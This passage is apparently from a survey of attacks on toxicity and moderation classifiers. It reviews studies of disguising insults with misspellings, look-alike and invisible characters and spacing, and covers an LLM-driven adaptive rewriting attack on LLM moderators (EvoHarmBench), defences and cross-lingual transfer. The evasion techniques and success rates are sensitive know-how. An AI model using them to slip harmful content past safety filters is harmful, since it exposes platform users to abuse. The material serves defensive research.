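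An attacker can evade a toxicity classifier without having its gradients or a copy of the model. Kurita and colleagues used public data to list words associated with toxicity, then disguised those words with misspellings, without querying the target classifiers. The recall of a BERT classifier fell from 0.91 to 0.60 on Wikipedia comments and from 0.72 to 0.34 on tweets. The attack also added harmless phrases, so the misspellings account for only part of the drop.

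Boucher and colleagues tested only changes that readers can't see. For each of 250 toxic sentences, an automatic search used scores from a toxicity classifier published by IBM to choose where to make up to five changes. Look-alikes, reordering and hidden deletions cut the share of sentences the classifier got right by up to 75%. In one example, hidden deletions lowered the toxicity score of "You are a coward and a fool" from 96.8% to 8.2%.

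Zero-width characters had no effect on IBM's classifier, or on two models for other tasks built on BERT and its smaller relative DistilBERT. Boucher and colleagues think these models' tokenisers probably discard the characters. They tested Perspective on 50 sentences and found it vulnerable to at least three of the four kinds of change. In an experiment on a different language task, attackers who saw only the model's verdict had a top success rate of 79.6%, compared with 80.0% for those who saw its scores. This is worrying because it suggests that a forum user could find effective changes just by seeing whether a post appears.

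Two studies compared several visible and invisible changes. Kahu and Ahuja published theirs in 2025, but its references suggest they ran the experiments in 2019. They disguised English tweets and measured the share of all tweets that moved out of Perspective's toxic range. In a bachelor's thesis, Wunderlin tested 2,550 German posts and comments from three datasets on Perspective and HateMonitors, a classifier that combines multilingual BERT with a second multilingual encoder. Wunderlin used Perspective's score for attacks on identity groups, with a threshold of 0.65.

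| Change | Kahu and Ahuja: English tweets moved out of the toxic range | Wunderlin: F1 of German Perspective | Wunderlin: F1 of HateMonitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Typos | 31% | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| Zero-width characters | 47% | – | – |
| Look-alike letters | 57% | – | – |
| Some extra spaces | – | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| All spaces removed | 80% | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| Digits for letters | – | 0.00 | 0.00 |
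| Spaces between all letters | – | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Typos did the least damage in both studies, but the table isn't a fair ranking of the changes. Kahu and Ahuja put typos, look-alikes and zero-width characters only into the most toxic words, but they removed every space in the tweet. Wunderlin's digits and spaces also affected nearly every word. The most damaging changes were therefore the most extensive, so the damage may depend as much on how much text was changed as on how it was changed. The German classifiers also performed poorly even on unaltered text. Only 213 of the 2,550 texts were hate speech, and HateMonitors reached 0.25 only after Wunderlin counted its "offensive" label as hate.

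In Wunderlin's raw scores, Perspective often gave German texts identical scores when a disguise left nothing familiar in them. With spaces between all the letters, 1,655 of the 2,550 texts scored exactly 0.070573, as did 1,155 texts with digits in place of letters. Wunderlin suspects that this was a default value for text the model couldn't process. When the spaces between words were removed instead, more than 1,500 texts shared a different score, 0.702169. Adding the word "Liebe" ("love") lowered nearly all of those scores to 0.070573. The model seems to have treated each run-together comment as one unknown word, so "Liebe", the only word it recognised, determined the score.

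Perspective's general toxicity score held up better. Wunderlin took the nine English sentences that Gröndahl and colleagues had attacked in 2018 and translated them into German, then removed the spaces from both versions and added "love" or "Liebe" again. The scores fell by an average of 0.28 in English and 0.37 in German. One German sentence accounts for much of the difference; without it, the German average was 0.32. Nine sentences are too few to show that either language is more vulnerable.

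The other German study, *White-Box Attacks on Hate-speech BERT Classifiers in German* (Khan, Shahid and Singh, 2022), found much higher success rates for character changes than for word changes. Khan, Shahid and Singh trained GBERT, a German version of BERT, on two datasets, then chose which words to alter using the model's attention values, which indicate how strongly each word influences the others.

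| Dataset | Accuracy before attack | Character-level success | Word-level success |
|---|---|---|---|
| HASOC 2019 | 84% | 73.1% | 4.0% |
| GermEval 2021 | 69% | 93.5% | 49.8% |

This seems to contradict *HateBench*, where word-level attacks did best, but the rules were different. Khan and colleagues accepted a word change only if the new word was the same part of speech and an automatic measure rated the whole text as very similar to the original. They set no such condition for misspellings, and some of their published examples have errors in about half the words. They report no test of whether people could still understand the texts. Still, the results show that a monolingual encoder trained entirely on German had the same weakness as its English counterparts. The higher rates on GermEval may partly reflect a weaker classifier, since a model that is right only 69% of the time probably has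 many texts close to its threshold.

### Have newer models learned the misspellings?

Evidence suggests that large models recognise words with some kinds of character changes as easily as the originals, but not words with other kinds. Training on enormous amounts of internet text, which is full of typos, slang and deliberate misspellings, could help them recognise changes such as "stup1d" for "stupid".

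Classifiers are most robust to common typos and a few digits substituted for letters. Kahu and Ahuja found, as Gröndahl and colleagues had, that Perspective later gave high scores to the misspellings that had fooled it in 2017. In 2026, Hummel and colleagues failed to fool a DistilBERT spam filter, and changes such as "netw0rk cust0mer" shifted most of its scores only modestly. But spam usually contains many clues, such as "WINNER!!" and a claim code, so plenty remain after a few words are misspelled, while a short insult may contain only one.

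Recognising familiar misspellings doesn't protect a classifier against an attacker who searches for unfamiliar ones. In the 2026 reruns by Becker and colleagues, DeepWordBug's misspellings still evaded Perspective about as often as in *HateBench*. The newer OpenAI model, a September 2024 version of omni-moderation, was only slightly harder to evade.

Putting digits throughout a text can lower its toxicity score much more than putting them in a word or two. Wunderlin disguised one German sentence to different degrees. Its Perspective score was 0.95 unaltered and 0.97 with digits in two words, but it fell to 0.61 with three words disguised and to 0.33 with digits in every word that allowed them. Wunderlin also summarises Jigsaw's own tests in English, which showed a similar decline for the newer version of Perspective that processes characters. The tests measured AUC, the probability that a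 random toxic comment scores higher than a random harmless one, which is 50% for guessing. AUC fell from 86.1% on clean text to 58.7% when each letter had a 50% chance of replacement. A model that processes characters can evidently lose most of its ability to tell toxic comments from harmless ones, though many people would also struggle with such text.

For look-alikes and invisible characters, how the text is processed before it reaches the model matters more than what the model has learned. IBM's classifier appears to have resisted zero-width characters because its tokeniser discarded them, but it still failed on look-alikes. Users rarely post such characters by accident, so ordinary text gives a model few chances to learn them. Spacing is an intermediate case. Hummel and colleagues' spam filter coped with a few extra spaces, but there is little evidence that classifiers can handle text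 with no spaces or with a space after every letter.

General LLMs seem to read disguised text better than the small classifiers that often screen their input. HiddenLayer's altered prompts got past the classifiers but drew the same response from the target LLM as the originals. *Broken-Token* describes the same gap for prompts in ciphers and other encodings. An LLM moderator might therefore recognise an insult that an encoder misses. But neither study measured how well LLMs judge whether a disguised post breaks a policy, which is a different task from answering a disguised prompt.

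LLM moderators have weak points of their own. *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation* (2025) used the gradients of Llama Guard 2, a safety model with eight billion parameters, to attack it on 2,000 English texts. The attack succeeded on 80.45% of them, whereas attacks developed on BERT and RoBERTa had almost no effect on the model. These attacks changed vectors inside the model rather than letters in the text, so the 80.45% is a worst case that nobody could reproduce by typing a post. The strongest general models of 2026 may do much better on misspelt insults, but none of these studies tested them.

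## Defences, and how far they hold against other attacks and datasets

An operator can clean up a disguised post before the classifier reads it, train the classifier on disguised posts, or change the model itself. Every defence depends on a guess about what attackers will do. Most also make moderation of ordinary posts worse, often by causing the site to hide more harmless comments.

### Cleaning up the text first

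Normalisation rewrites unusual characters and spellings into a standard form, so that a disguised "stupid" reaches the classifier as "stupid". Unicode's tables link many decorative characters to the ordinary letters they are variants of, and a program can convert all of these in one step. Look-alikes from other alphabets, such as the Cyrillic "a", need a separate list because the tables don't treat them as variants of Latin letters.

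Misspellings are harder, because the program has to judge how close two words are. The usual measure is edit distance, the smallest number of single-letter insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one word into the other. Kurita and colleagues describe a 2017 method that customises this distance to match disguised words to their originals. If replacing "i" with "1" counts as 0.1 and every other change counts as 1, "stup1d" is 0.1 away from "stupid" and "stuipd" is 2 away. A normaliser with a cut-off of 0.5 restores only "stup1d". Raising the cut-off to 2 restores both, but the normaliser would then also change "puppet" to the insult "muppet", which is only 1 away, in a parent's question about a puppet show. Leaving dictionary words unchanged would prevent this error, but the normaliser would then miss "duck" when the user meant a swear word.

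Kurita and colleagues object that people have to write the costs by hand and that attackers can easily get around such inflexible rules. They object similarly to lists of known disguises, which somebody has to compile. A neural spell-checker from the same period needs no such rules, but they say it fails on look-alike letters and on anagrams such as "there" and "three". They give no false-positive rates for any of these methods. The methods all depend on the defender having foreseen the disguise, and none helps against a word-level attack.

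### Training on disguised examples

Adversarial training adds disguised texts to the training data and keeps their correct labels. "Stuipd" then appears in comments labelled as toxic, and the model can learn what that odd run of pieces means. Bespalov, Bhabesh and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Building a Robust Toxicity Predictor*, describe the aim as finding the classifier *f* that minimises

average over all (*x*, *y*) of [ *L*(*f*(*x*), *y*) + λ · *L*(*f*(*x′*), *y*) ]

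where *x* is a training text, *y* is its correct label, *x′* is the version of *x* that an attack produces, and *L* measures the model's error. With λ at 0, this is ordinary training. A larger λ makes mistakes on disguised text count for more, possibly at the expense of ordinary text. Since *x′* depends on the model, the developers should ideally repeat the attack after every adjustment. That would be slow, so Bespalov and colleagues train a model normally, attack it, add the altered texts to the data and train it again.

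Kurita and colleagues used a simpler version that added the same kinds of noise to the training comments as their attack added to the test comments. BERT's recall on attacked Wikipedia comments rose from 0.60 to 0.77. The robustness gap, the score on clean text minus the score on the same text after perturbation, shrank from 0.31 to 0.14. On tweets, recall rose only from 0.34 to 0.45, well short of the 0.72 that BERT had reached on clean tweets. Misspellings had caused most of the drop in recall. When the researchers applied each part of the attack separately to the Wikipedia comments, recall was 0.61 with misspellings and 0.88 with added harmless phrases.

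The training also made BERT worse on clean text. Its F1 score on unaltered Wikipedia comments fell from 0.685 to 0.653, while recall hardly changed. These figures imply that about 45 of every 100 comments BERT flagged were harmless before the training and about 49 afterwards, and that the number of false positives rose by roughly 15%. Kurita and colleagues think the model probably overfitted to the noise.

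They also point out that this defence assumes the defender knows how the attacker will change words and which words the attacker will choose. Attackers can easily change their word list. In this experiment the defender had exactly the attacker's list, so the recovery may be close to a best case.

Bespalov and colleagues at Amazon tested stronger attacks with ToxicTrap, a method that searches word by word, as TextFooler does, but can use misspellings and look-alike characters as well as synonyms. One of their three target models could give a comment several labels at once, such as insult and threat. To succeed against this model, the attack had to remove every toxic label and switch on the "benign" one. It still succeeded on 98.75% of the toxic comments that the model had originally caught, using an average of 49 queries per comment.

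| Target model | Attack success before training | Attack success after training | Macro F1 on clean text, before | Macro F1 on clean text, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia comments, toxic or not | 99% | 60% | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Wikipedia comments, several labels | 99% | 72% | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Tweets, three classes | 72% | 11% | 0.73 | 0.74 |

Training on ToxicTrap's examples helped greatly on tweets and much less on Wikipedia comments. Attacks on the tweet model also took about 75 queries instead of 48. Unlike in Kurita and colleagues' experiment, scores on clean text didn't fall. This may be because ToxicTrap changes only a few words in each text, so the new examples look more like ordinary writing.

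Some of the replacements cast doubt on these success rates, though. In one tweet, ToxicTrap replaced a swear word describing a concert tour with "lousy", and the classifier labelled the result harmless, as many people would. If developers add the altered tweet to the training data with its original label, they teach the model that "lousy" is offensive. Bespalov and colleagues filter the altered texts with automatic measures of meaning and grammar but report no check by human readers.

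### Models that read characters

Another approach is to replace the subword tokeniser, because it turns a small change in spelling into a large change in the model's input. Kurita and colleagues built a model that constructs each word's vector from its letters and then adjusts it using the surrounding words. They disguised 70% of the words in a large body of web text and comments and trained the model to predict the originals. Because it uses context, such a model can in principle treat "duck" as a bird in a sentence about swimming and as a disguised swear word elsewhere. The classifier works from the model's internal vectors, combined with ordinary word vectors, rather than from corrected text.

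This defence assumes that the defender knows what kinds of misspelling to expect, but not which words the attacker will disguise. That assumption is weaker than the one behind adversarial training, and probably safer, because there are a limited number of ways to misspell a word and keep it readable.

The improvement was modest. With misspellings alone, the new model's recall was 0.64 on Wikipedia comments, compared with 0.61 for BERT, and 0.35 on tweets, compared with 0.31. Added harmless phrases hurt the new model more than they hurt BERT on Wikipedia comments, where its recall was 0.81 and BERT's was 0.88. On clean tweets, its recall was slightly higher than BERT's but its F1 score was lower, at 0.67 compared with 0.73. These scores imply that about 40% of the tweets it flagged were harmless, compared with about 26% for BERT. Both percentages are rough because the test set had only 860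 tweets.

Since the two models had different weaknesses, Kurita and colleagues also averaged the models' scores. On Wikipedia comments with both misspellings and added phrases, this raised recall from about 0.60 for each model alone to 0.73. But F1 fell slightly, so much of the gain came from flagging more comments, both toxic and non-toxic. After adversarial training of both models, averaging gave a recall of 0.80 and the best F1 score.

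*A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Tran and colleagues, 2022) describes Perspective's newer model, which also starts from characters. The model learns how to group neighbouring characters into blocks, then shortens the sequence so that later layers have less to process. Without this shortening, models that read characters or bytes (the units in which computers store text) are slow, because a comment has several times as many characters as subword pieces. Reading characters makes "stuipd" look more like "stupid", but it doesn't make a Cyrillic "a" look like a Latin one or a "4" look like an "A". The model has to learn those resemblances from examples, which may be part of the reason it did so badly in Jigsaw's test with heavy digit substitution. The AUC figures from that test don't measure false positives at any particular threshold, so an operator can't use them to work out how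 many harmless comments the site would hide.

### Switching off attention heads

Each layer of an encoder contains several attention heads, which calculate how much information each piece of the text should take from the other pieces. BERT's standard version has 144 heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers. *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation* tests whether a few of these heads are responsible for a classifier's weakness. The researchers attacked BERT and RoBERTa with word swaps chosen using the models' gradients, then set the output of each head to zero in turn. If the error on the attacked texts fell, that head had helped the attack succeed. As a defence, they permanently switched off the two worst heads, which requires no retraining.

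They compared this with two kinds of adversarial training. One shifts the vectors slightly in the direction that most increases the model's error, then trains on the result. The other, augmentation, adds attacked texts to the training data, one for every three clean texts. The datasets were Jigsaw (Wikipedia comments) and ToxiGen (machine-written statements about minority groups). Each table cell gives accuracy on attacked texts, then on clean texts.

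| Model and dataset | No defence | Two heads off | Nudged vectors | Augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, Jigsaw | 0%, 95% | 66%, 95% | 43%, 95% | 66%, 89% |
| RoBERTa, Jigsaw | 0%, 94% | 73%, 94% | 69%, 95% | 59%, 84% |
| BERT, ToxiGen | 0%, 82% | 29%, 81% | 35%, 83% | 45%, 83% |
| RoBERTa, ToxiGen | 0%, 86% | 30%, 86% | 39%, 87% | 59%, 86% |

On Jigsaw, switching off two heads seems to work as well as any retraining, with almost no downside. But the attack targeted harmless comments as well as toxic ones. Only 583 of the 7,400 Jigsaw comments were toxic, and the attack succeeded on 2,415 comments against RoBERTa. At least three-quarters of those successes were therefore harmless comments that the attack got flagged as toxic, the reverse of evasion. A change that only made the model less likely to label anything toxic would correct most of them.

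That seems to be largely what happened. The researchers also measured how much accuracy fell on clean text as they varied the share of toxic comments. For RoBERTa on Jigsaw, switching off the heads lowered accuracy by 1.7 percentage points when 10% of the comments were toxic and by 36.9 points when 90% were. Together, these figures imply that the model missed about 41 more of every 100 ordinary toxic comments and wrongly flagged about 3 fewer of every 100 harmless ones. This is hard to see from the clean accuracy in the table because so few of the comments were toxic. An operator worried about evasion would probably be better off without this defence.

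RoBERTa on ToxiGen is a fairer test, since about 45% of the attacked texts there were toxic. Augmentation worked twice as well there as switching off attention heads, and it did not reduce clean accuracy. On Jigsaw, however, augmentation cut RoBERTa's clean accuracy to 84%, below the 92% that a system would get by flagging nothing. Even if the model missed all 8 toxic comments in every 100, it must also have flagged at least 8 harmless ones.

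The figures for nudged vectors also call for caution, because they come from the best of ten rounds of training. RoBERTa scored 69% on attacked Jigsaw comments in its best round, but 12% after one more. Developers would have to keep attacking their own model during training to know which round to stop at.

### When the attack changes

A defence is of limited use if its benefit doesn't carry over to attacks, datasets or languages it wasn't built for. Kurita and colleagues cite a machine translation result in which training on artificial noise made systems more robust to similar noise but not to people's natural errors. *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation* identified the vulnerable heads using half of the attacked texts and got nearly the same results on the other half. Both halves came from the same attack, though, so the test doesn't show whether the results hold for other attacks.

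Bespalov and colleagues tested whether adversarial training protects a classifier against an attack it wasn't trained on. They trained their tweet classifier on examples from five existing attacks, including TextFooler, TextBugger and DeepWordBug, and then attacked it with ToxicTrap. ToxicTrap's success rate fell from 72% to 6%, compared with 11% for the classifier trained on ToxicTrap's own examples, so by this measure the protection carried over fully.

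But ToxicTrap wasn't very new to this classifier. TextBugger inserts, deletes and swaps characters, substitutes look-alikes and replaces words with their nearest neighbours in a set of word vectors. ToxicTrap makes all the same kinds of change using the same vectors, but considers 20 neighbours for each word instead of 5. The result is good evidence that training on a mixture of attacks protects against new combinations of the changes in those attacks, but it doesn't show whether the protection extends to other kinds of change. Bespalov and colleagues describe runs that held out one attack at a time, which would come closer to showing this, but they give no figures.

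With the broader protection, macro F1 on clean tweets fell from 0.73 to 0.69, and average recall over the three classes fell from 0.71 to 0.64. Training the classifier on one attack had lowered neither measure.

In *destroR*, Ahmed, Shareen and colleagues (2025) ran a larger comparison in Bangla. Their classifiers label texts as positive, negative or neutral. Synonym swaps can change these labels more easily than toxicity labels, because many neutral words have faintly positive or negative near-synonyms. They trained five models on each of four datasets, then trained them further on paraphrases, on texts translated into English and back, or on examples from all their attack families together. They then attacked every model in five ways.

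Training on "all attack families" gave the lowest success rate for each attack, or tied for it, but the differences were small. The strongest attack, BAE, uses a language model to suggest replacement words. It succeeded on 56.2% of texts after training on paraphrases, 54.8% after training on back-translations and 51.7% after training on all families. For the other attacks, the best and worst kinds of training were less than 3 points apart. Ahmed and colleagues used a single random seed, so some of these differences could be due to chance. It is also unclear whether "all attack families" included BAE and TextFooler. If it did, the lower figures for those two attacks don't show how well the defence works against unseen attacks.

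More basically, the study gives no matched results for models without any adversarial training, a comparison Ahmed and colleagues describe as still under way. Without it, readers can rank the kinds of training but can't tell whether any of them helped. In a separate test on one undefended model, the paraphrase attack succeeded on about 13% of texts, lower than the 14.1% average after the best training. The models and test data differed, so this doesn't prove that the training did harm, but the size of any benefit remains unknown.

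The choice of model mattered more than the kind of training. BAE succeeded on 40.2% of texts against MuRIL, a model for Indian languages, and on 64.2% against BanglishBERT, which specialises in Bangla. That gap is five times the gap between the best and worst kinds of training. Kurita and colleagues noticed a similar pattern in English, where the classifiers that were weakest before adversarial training tended to stay weak after it.

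### When the dataset changes

Classifiers often have trouble with a new dataset even without an attack. In *Robust Hate Speech Detection in Social Media*, Antypas and Camacho-Collados (2023) collected the English tweets from 13 hate speech datasets and trained models on individual datasets and on the whole collection. One model trained on a dataset of sexist tweets scored a macro F1 of 0.87 on that dataset, but 0.52 on another that also deals largely with sexism. Datasets on the same subject differ in the keywords researchers used to find the tweets and in what the annotators counted as hate.

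The best model averaged 0.71 across the test sets when trained on the whole collection, compared with 0.61 when trained on the best single dataset. Part of the gain came from having more data. To separate the effect of size from that of variety, Antypas and Camacho-Collados drew a mixed sample from all the datasets, no larger than the best single one. Another of their models, BERTweet, averaged 0.69 with about 5,300 mixed tweets and 0.58 with the same number from one source, so variety alone improved the score considerably.

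Antypas and Camacho-Collados tested only clean text, but their results are also relevant to attacks. Most attack studies count only texts that the classifier caught before the attack. If a classifier catches far fewer texts on a new dataset, the attack success rate is measured on a different and probably easier set, since the texts it still catches are likely to be the most blatant. The rate could stay the same, or even fall, while much more abuse gets through overall.

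Another way to prepare a classifier for unexpected inputs is to train it on deliberately varied test cases. HateCheck contains 3,728 short sentences that test 29 skills, grouped into 11 classes. One skill is recognising hate expressed as a question, and one class covers respellings, including swapped letters, missing letters and extra spaces. In *Checking HATECHECK*, Luz de Araujo and Roth (2022) trained BERT on ordinary tweets and then on part of HateCheck, leaving out one skill or one whole class at a time.

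Accuracy on a left-out skill improved when the model was trained on other skills from the same class, but did not change significantly when the whole class was left out of training. Results for spelling aren't reported separately. If the same pattern holds there, training on swapped letters should help with missing letters, but training on questions and negations shouldn't help with either spelling error.

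The extra training also made BERT significantly worse on ordinary tweets. In one, someone had typed a request for a scholarship with a space after every letter, and BERT's probability that the tweet was not hateful fell from 98% to 1% after the training. Every respelled sentence in HateCheck is hateful, so BERT had apparently learned to treat odd spacing as a sign of hate. Adversarial training can easily teach a model the same shortcut, because developers mainly disguise toxic words. They can counter this by adding disguised harmless texts to the training data. Luz de Araujo and Roth suggest a similar remedy, which is to train with tests in which a change of spelling should not change the model's answer.

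The order of the training data may matter too. In a 2025 study that fine-tuned classifiers on one dataset after another, attack success rose for some orders and fell for others. An operator who adds a dataset to improve coverage therefore can't assume the classifier will stay as hard to evade.

### Attackers who keep adapting

The researchers tested all the defences above against attacks they had fixed in advance. Real users can see which posts disappear and try something else. *EvoHarmBench* (Jian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) simulated this adaptation with 5,002 real posts from Chinese shopping, social media and local-service platforms. The posts fall into five categories of roughly equal size: abuse, pornography, gambling and fraud, spam, and advertising that draws users to other sites.

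The researchers sorted the posts into 229 groups with similar meanings and disguises. A language model, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, rewrote the posts in a group, and the LLM moderator under test judged the rewrites. DeepSeek then compared each rewrite with the original and scored from 0 to 1 how recognisable the harmful meaning would still be to a reader. After reviewing the failures, DeepSeek proposed a new approach for the whole group, and the system kept it only if the group's overall score improved. The process ran for twelve rounds. A rewrite counted as a success if the moderator let it through and its recognisability score was at least 0.5.

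| Moderator | Missed before rewriting | Success after twelve rounds | Success on abusive posts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 31.7% | 73.1% | 46.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36.2% | 73.2% | 57.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.1% | 73.0% | 48.3% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 39.5% | 82.8% | 62.2% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 39.6% | 85.4% | 73.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 41.3% | 86.2% | 71.1% |
| GLM 5.1 | 43.3% | 88.8% | 78.6% |
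| Average | 38.4% | 80.3% | 62.5% |

The 80.3% average includes a lot of material that a toxicity classifier wouldn't handle, such as gambling adverts. The average for abuse was 62.5%, the lowest of the five categories. Success rose quickly in the first few rounds and then levelled off, so an attacker wouldn't need all twelve rounds.

The choice of posts also affects these figures. Every post in the collection had already escaped a platform's moderation and stayed up until users reported it. The moderators therefore missed 38.4% of posts that somebody had already disguised well, and they would presumably miss fewer ordinary ones. For the same reason, the 80.3% figure does not estimate how much of all harmful content a determined user could get published. The rise of 42 points is more informative, because the posts and the moderators' instructions were the same before and after.

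Readability is the other weak point, because DeepSeek both wrote the disguises and labelled whether people could see through them. Jian and colleagues had people check 438 rewrites that had passed moderation. People recognised the harmful meaning in 228 (84%) of the 272 that DeepSeek had labelled recognisable, and in 128 (77%) of the 166 that it had labelled unrecognisable. Jian and colleagues conclude that their success rates are a conservative lower bound.

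That doesn't quite follow. If 84% of the counted successes were real, the 80.3% average falls to about 67%. The amount to add back for wrongly rejected rewrites depends on how many of them had passed moderation, which the averages don't show. The corrected figure would be between about 67%, if none of the remaining rewrites had passed, and about 83%, if all of them had, so it would still be far above 38.4%.

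The results also depend heavily on the attacker's model. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, the attack success rate was 73.0% with DeepSeek, 39.9% with the smaller Qwen3-32B and 12.3% with GPT-5.5, which mostly refused to help or produced harmless rewrites. Gemini missed 37.1% of the original posts, so rewriting them with Qwen3-32B added almost nothing. Some of the difference between attacker models may come from the scoring, because each model judged its own rewrites.

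Disguises developed against one moderator also worked against others, but less often. Jian and colleagues took 1,000 final rewrites made for each of GPT-5.5, Claude and Gemini and tried them unchanged on the other two. The rewrites succeeded 72–77% of the time against the original moderator and 49–55% against the others, still well above the rates for posts without rewriting. Switching to another moderator would therefore stop only about half of the disguised posts.

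The study didn't measure false positives, so a moderator that blocked every post would have had a perfect score. Some of the differences between models may reflect strictness more than understanding. At least one set of instructions, for advertising, told the moderators to let a post through when the evidence was insufficient.

Jian and colleagues also tested a defence that many platforms could afford. They fine-tuned three small models on 5,000 expert-labelled posts from a real moderation system. The posts, half of them harmful, covered the same five categories as the test.

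| Model | Attack success before fine-tuning | Attack success after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 92.2% | 89.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 91.2% | 91.4% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 90.6% | 92.5% |

Only Qwen3-4B improved, mostly on pornography, where the attack success rate fell from 98.6% to 79.0%. The rate fell from 98.3% to 94.4% on abuse and rose slightly on spam and advertising. The test can't detect small improvements in the models when success rates are this close to 100%, because an attacker with twelve attempts succeeds anyway. Jian and colleagues also finalised the fine-tuning data before the attack began, so they didn't use adversarial training, which would have trained the models on the rewritten posts.

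## What it means for an attack to transfer between languages

The claim that attacks on toxicity classifiers "transfer poorly across languages" can mean four things, depending on what is supposed to carry over. Each meaning needs its own experiment, and evidence for one is weak evidence for the others.

| What might carry over | How to test it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| An altered text | Send the same text to a second model | "Stuipd" fools one classifier. Does it fool another? |
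| An attack method | Apply the method to the second language's own words | Swapping letters in "stupid" works. Does changing Spanish "idiota" to "idoita" work too? |
| A classifier's skill on clean text | Train on English, then test on unaltered Spanish | Does a classifier trained on "what an idiot" catch "qué idiota"? |
| A defence's benefit | Train on disguised English, then test on disguised Spanish | Does a classifier that has learned "stuipd" catch "idoita"? |

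### One can hold while another fails

Early research on transfer tested altered texts on different models, but only in English. *TextBugger* (2018), which introduced the attack of that name, found that comments altered to fool a simple statistical model also fooled ParallelDots, a commercial service, 54.3% of the time. *TaeBench* (2024) describes attacking one model with texts prepared on another as a major real-world use of altered texts. It tests a collection of altered texts on four moderation systems, including Llama Guard and OpenAI's.

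An attack method can work on a model even when texts altered to fool other models don't, as happened with Llama Guard 2 in *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation*. Direct attacks on Llama Guard 2 usually succeeded, but at most 15% of the texts altered to fool BERT or RoBERTa also fooled it. The 15% is a little low because it counts only texts that Llama Guard 2 had judged correctly before they were altered, and the model was right on only 69% of the unaltered statements. Correcting for that would raise the figure to roughly 22%.

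An altered text can hardly move between languages, because someone has to translate it first, and a translator may well read "stuipd" as "stupid". In *Lost In Translation*, Bhandari and Chen (2023) translated altered texts into another language and back, and found that six leading attacks lost their effect. A site that translates every post into English before classifying it may therefore get some protection. But an attacker can plan for this. When Bhandari and Chen included translation in the search for changes, the altered texts survived translation better.

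Defences can transfer between languages even when altered texts don't. In machine translation, *Is Robustness Transferable across Languages in Multilingual Neural Machine Translation?* (2023) found that robustness to misspellings transferred from one translation direction to others, though less easily when the source languages differed.

A classifier's ability to detect toxicity can also transfer to another language without its defence against misspellings. Training in English may teach a multilingual encoder to catch the Spanish insult "qué idiota", but the tokenizer splits the misspelling "idoita" into unfamiliar fragments. These may not resemble the fragments of "stuipd", which the model learned to catch in English.

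### Measuring how much of a defence carries over

Carry-over can be expressed as a ratio. It is a defence's gain in the target language when the model learned the defence in another language, divided by the gain when the model learned it in the target language:

carry-over = (*E* − *U*) / (*T* − *U*)

All three scores are for disguised text in the target language. *U* is the score of the undefended model, *E* is the score after training on disguised text from elsewhere, and *T* is the score after training on disguised text in the target language.

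Suppose a classifier catches 40% of disguised Spanish insults. After training on disguised English it catches 55%, and after training on disguised Spanish it catches 70%. Carry-over is (0.55 − 0.40) / (0.70 − 0.40) = 0.5, so training on English gives half the benefit of training on Spanish. Without the ratio, researchers could say that the defence transfers because detection rose by 15 points, or that it transfers poorly because detection is still 15 points below the level reached with Spanish training.

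A carry-over of 1 means training in the other language worked as well as training in the target language, and a negative value means it did harm. The comparison is fair only if the models start the same, train on similar amounts of data and are tested on the same texts.

The ratio is unreliable when the defence barely works even in the target language. If training on disguised Spanish had raised the score only from 40% to 42%, a one-point gain from English would give a carry-over of 0.5 and a three-point gain would give 1.5. Chance could easily explain that difference. The ratio also doesn't measure false positives, so researchers need to report the classifier's score on clean text.

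### How a low clean score can mislead

In a hypothetical test, two classifiers each receive 100 insults, first in clean form and then disguised. The attack success rate for each classifier counts only the insults it caught in clean form.

| Classifier | Caught when clean | Caught when disguised | Robustness gap (recall) | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 90 | 60 | 0.30 | 33% |
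| Weak | 40 | 36 | 0.04 | 10% |

The weak classifier looks more robust on both measures because it caught fewer insults before they were disguised, but it misses 64 disguised insults and the strong one misses 40. A low clean score can also hide robustness. Someone who saw only that the weak classifier caught 36 disguised insults might blame the disguise, which reduced the number it caught by only four.

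Manafi and Krishnaswamy (2024), in *Cross-Lingual Transfer Robustness to Lower-Resource Languages on Adversarial Datasets*, report an example from a different task, finding the names of people, places and organisations in a text. They trained one copy of mBERT on Arabic and another on Farsi, then tested both on Farsi. Replacing names and nearby words lowered the Arabic-trained model's F1 score only from 0.450 to 0.449, while the Farsi-trained model's fell from 0.903 to 0.567. The Arabic-trained model still scored lower on the altered text, although its small drop makes it look almost perfectly robust.

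It probably also faced fewer changes, because the researchers replaced words that appeared in both the training and test data, and only about 20% of the words in the Farsi names appeared in the Arabic data. Manafi and Krishnaswamy suggest that models trained on a larger language may have stronger internal representations. But the advantage disappeared in their other task, choosing the right title for a section of a Wikipedia article. There, mBERT lost an average of 5.5 percentage points when trained on another language and 5.4 when trained on the target language.

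A model can also appear safe because it doesn't understand a harmful request. In *Exploring Adversarial Robustness and Safety Alignment in Multilingual Multi-Modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) sent harmful requests to models that accept both images and text. Two of them, PALO and PARROT, gave unsafe answers to 24–33% of requests in languages they handled well, such as English and French. PALO's rate was only 6% in Bengali and 4% in Urdu, but it rarely refused in those languages either. It mostly gave irrelevant answers because it hadn't understood the request, which Malik and colleagues call "safety-by-failure". Qwen3-VL, which had multilingual data throughout its training, gave unsafe answers more often in Bengali (16%) than in English (3%).

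A weak classifier can also have a very high attack success rate. If many of its correct answers are barely better than guesses, almost any change to the text can overturn them.

### A synonym attack in up to 70 languages

*Beyond Weaponization* (Lent, 2025) tested whether an attack method still works when rebuilt for other languages. It ran TextFooler, the synonym attack also used in *HateBench*, in up to 70 languages, most of which had never been tested this way. The classifiers sorted text by topic, not toxicity, with six topics for Bible verses and seven for sentences from Wikimedia sites.

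Most of these languages lack the tools that TextFooler uses in English, so Lent had to do without them:

- **Stop-word lists.** These tell the English version to skip common words such as "the". Lent let the attack consider every word.
- **Synonym vectors.** The English version uses word vectors designed for finding synonyms. Lent used FastText, a general set available for 157 languages, and lowered the minimum similarity from 0.7 to 0.6.
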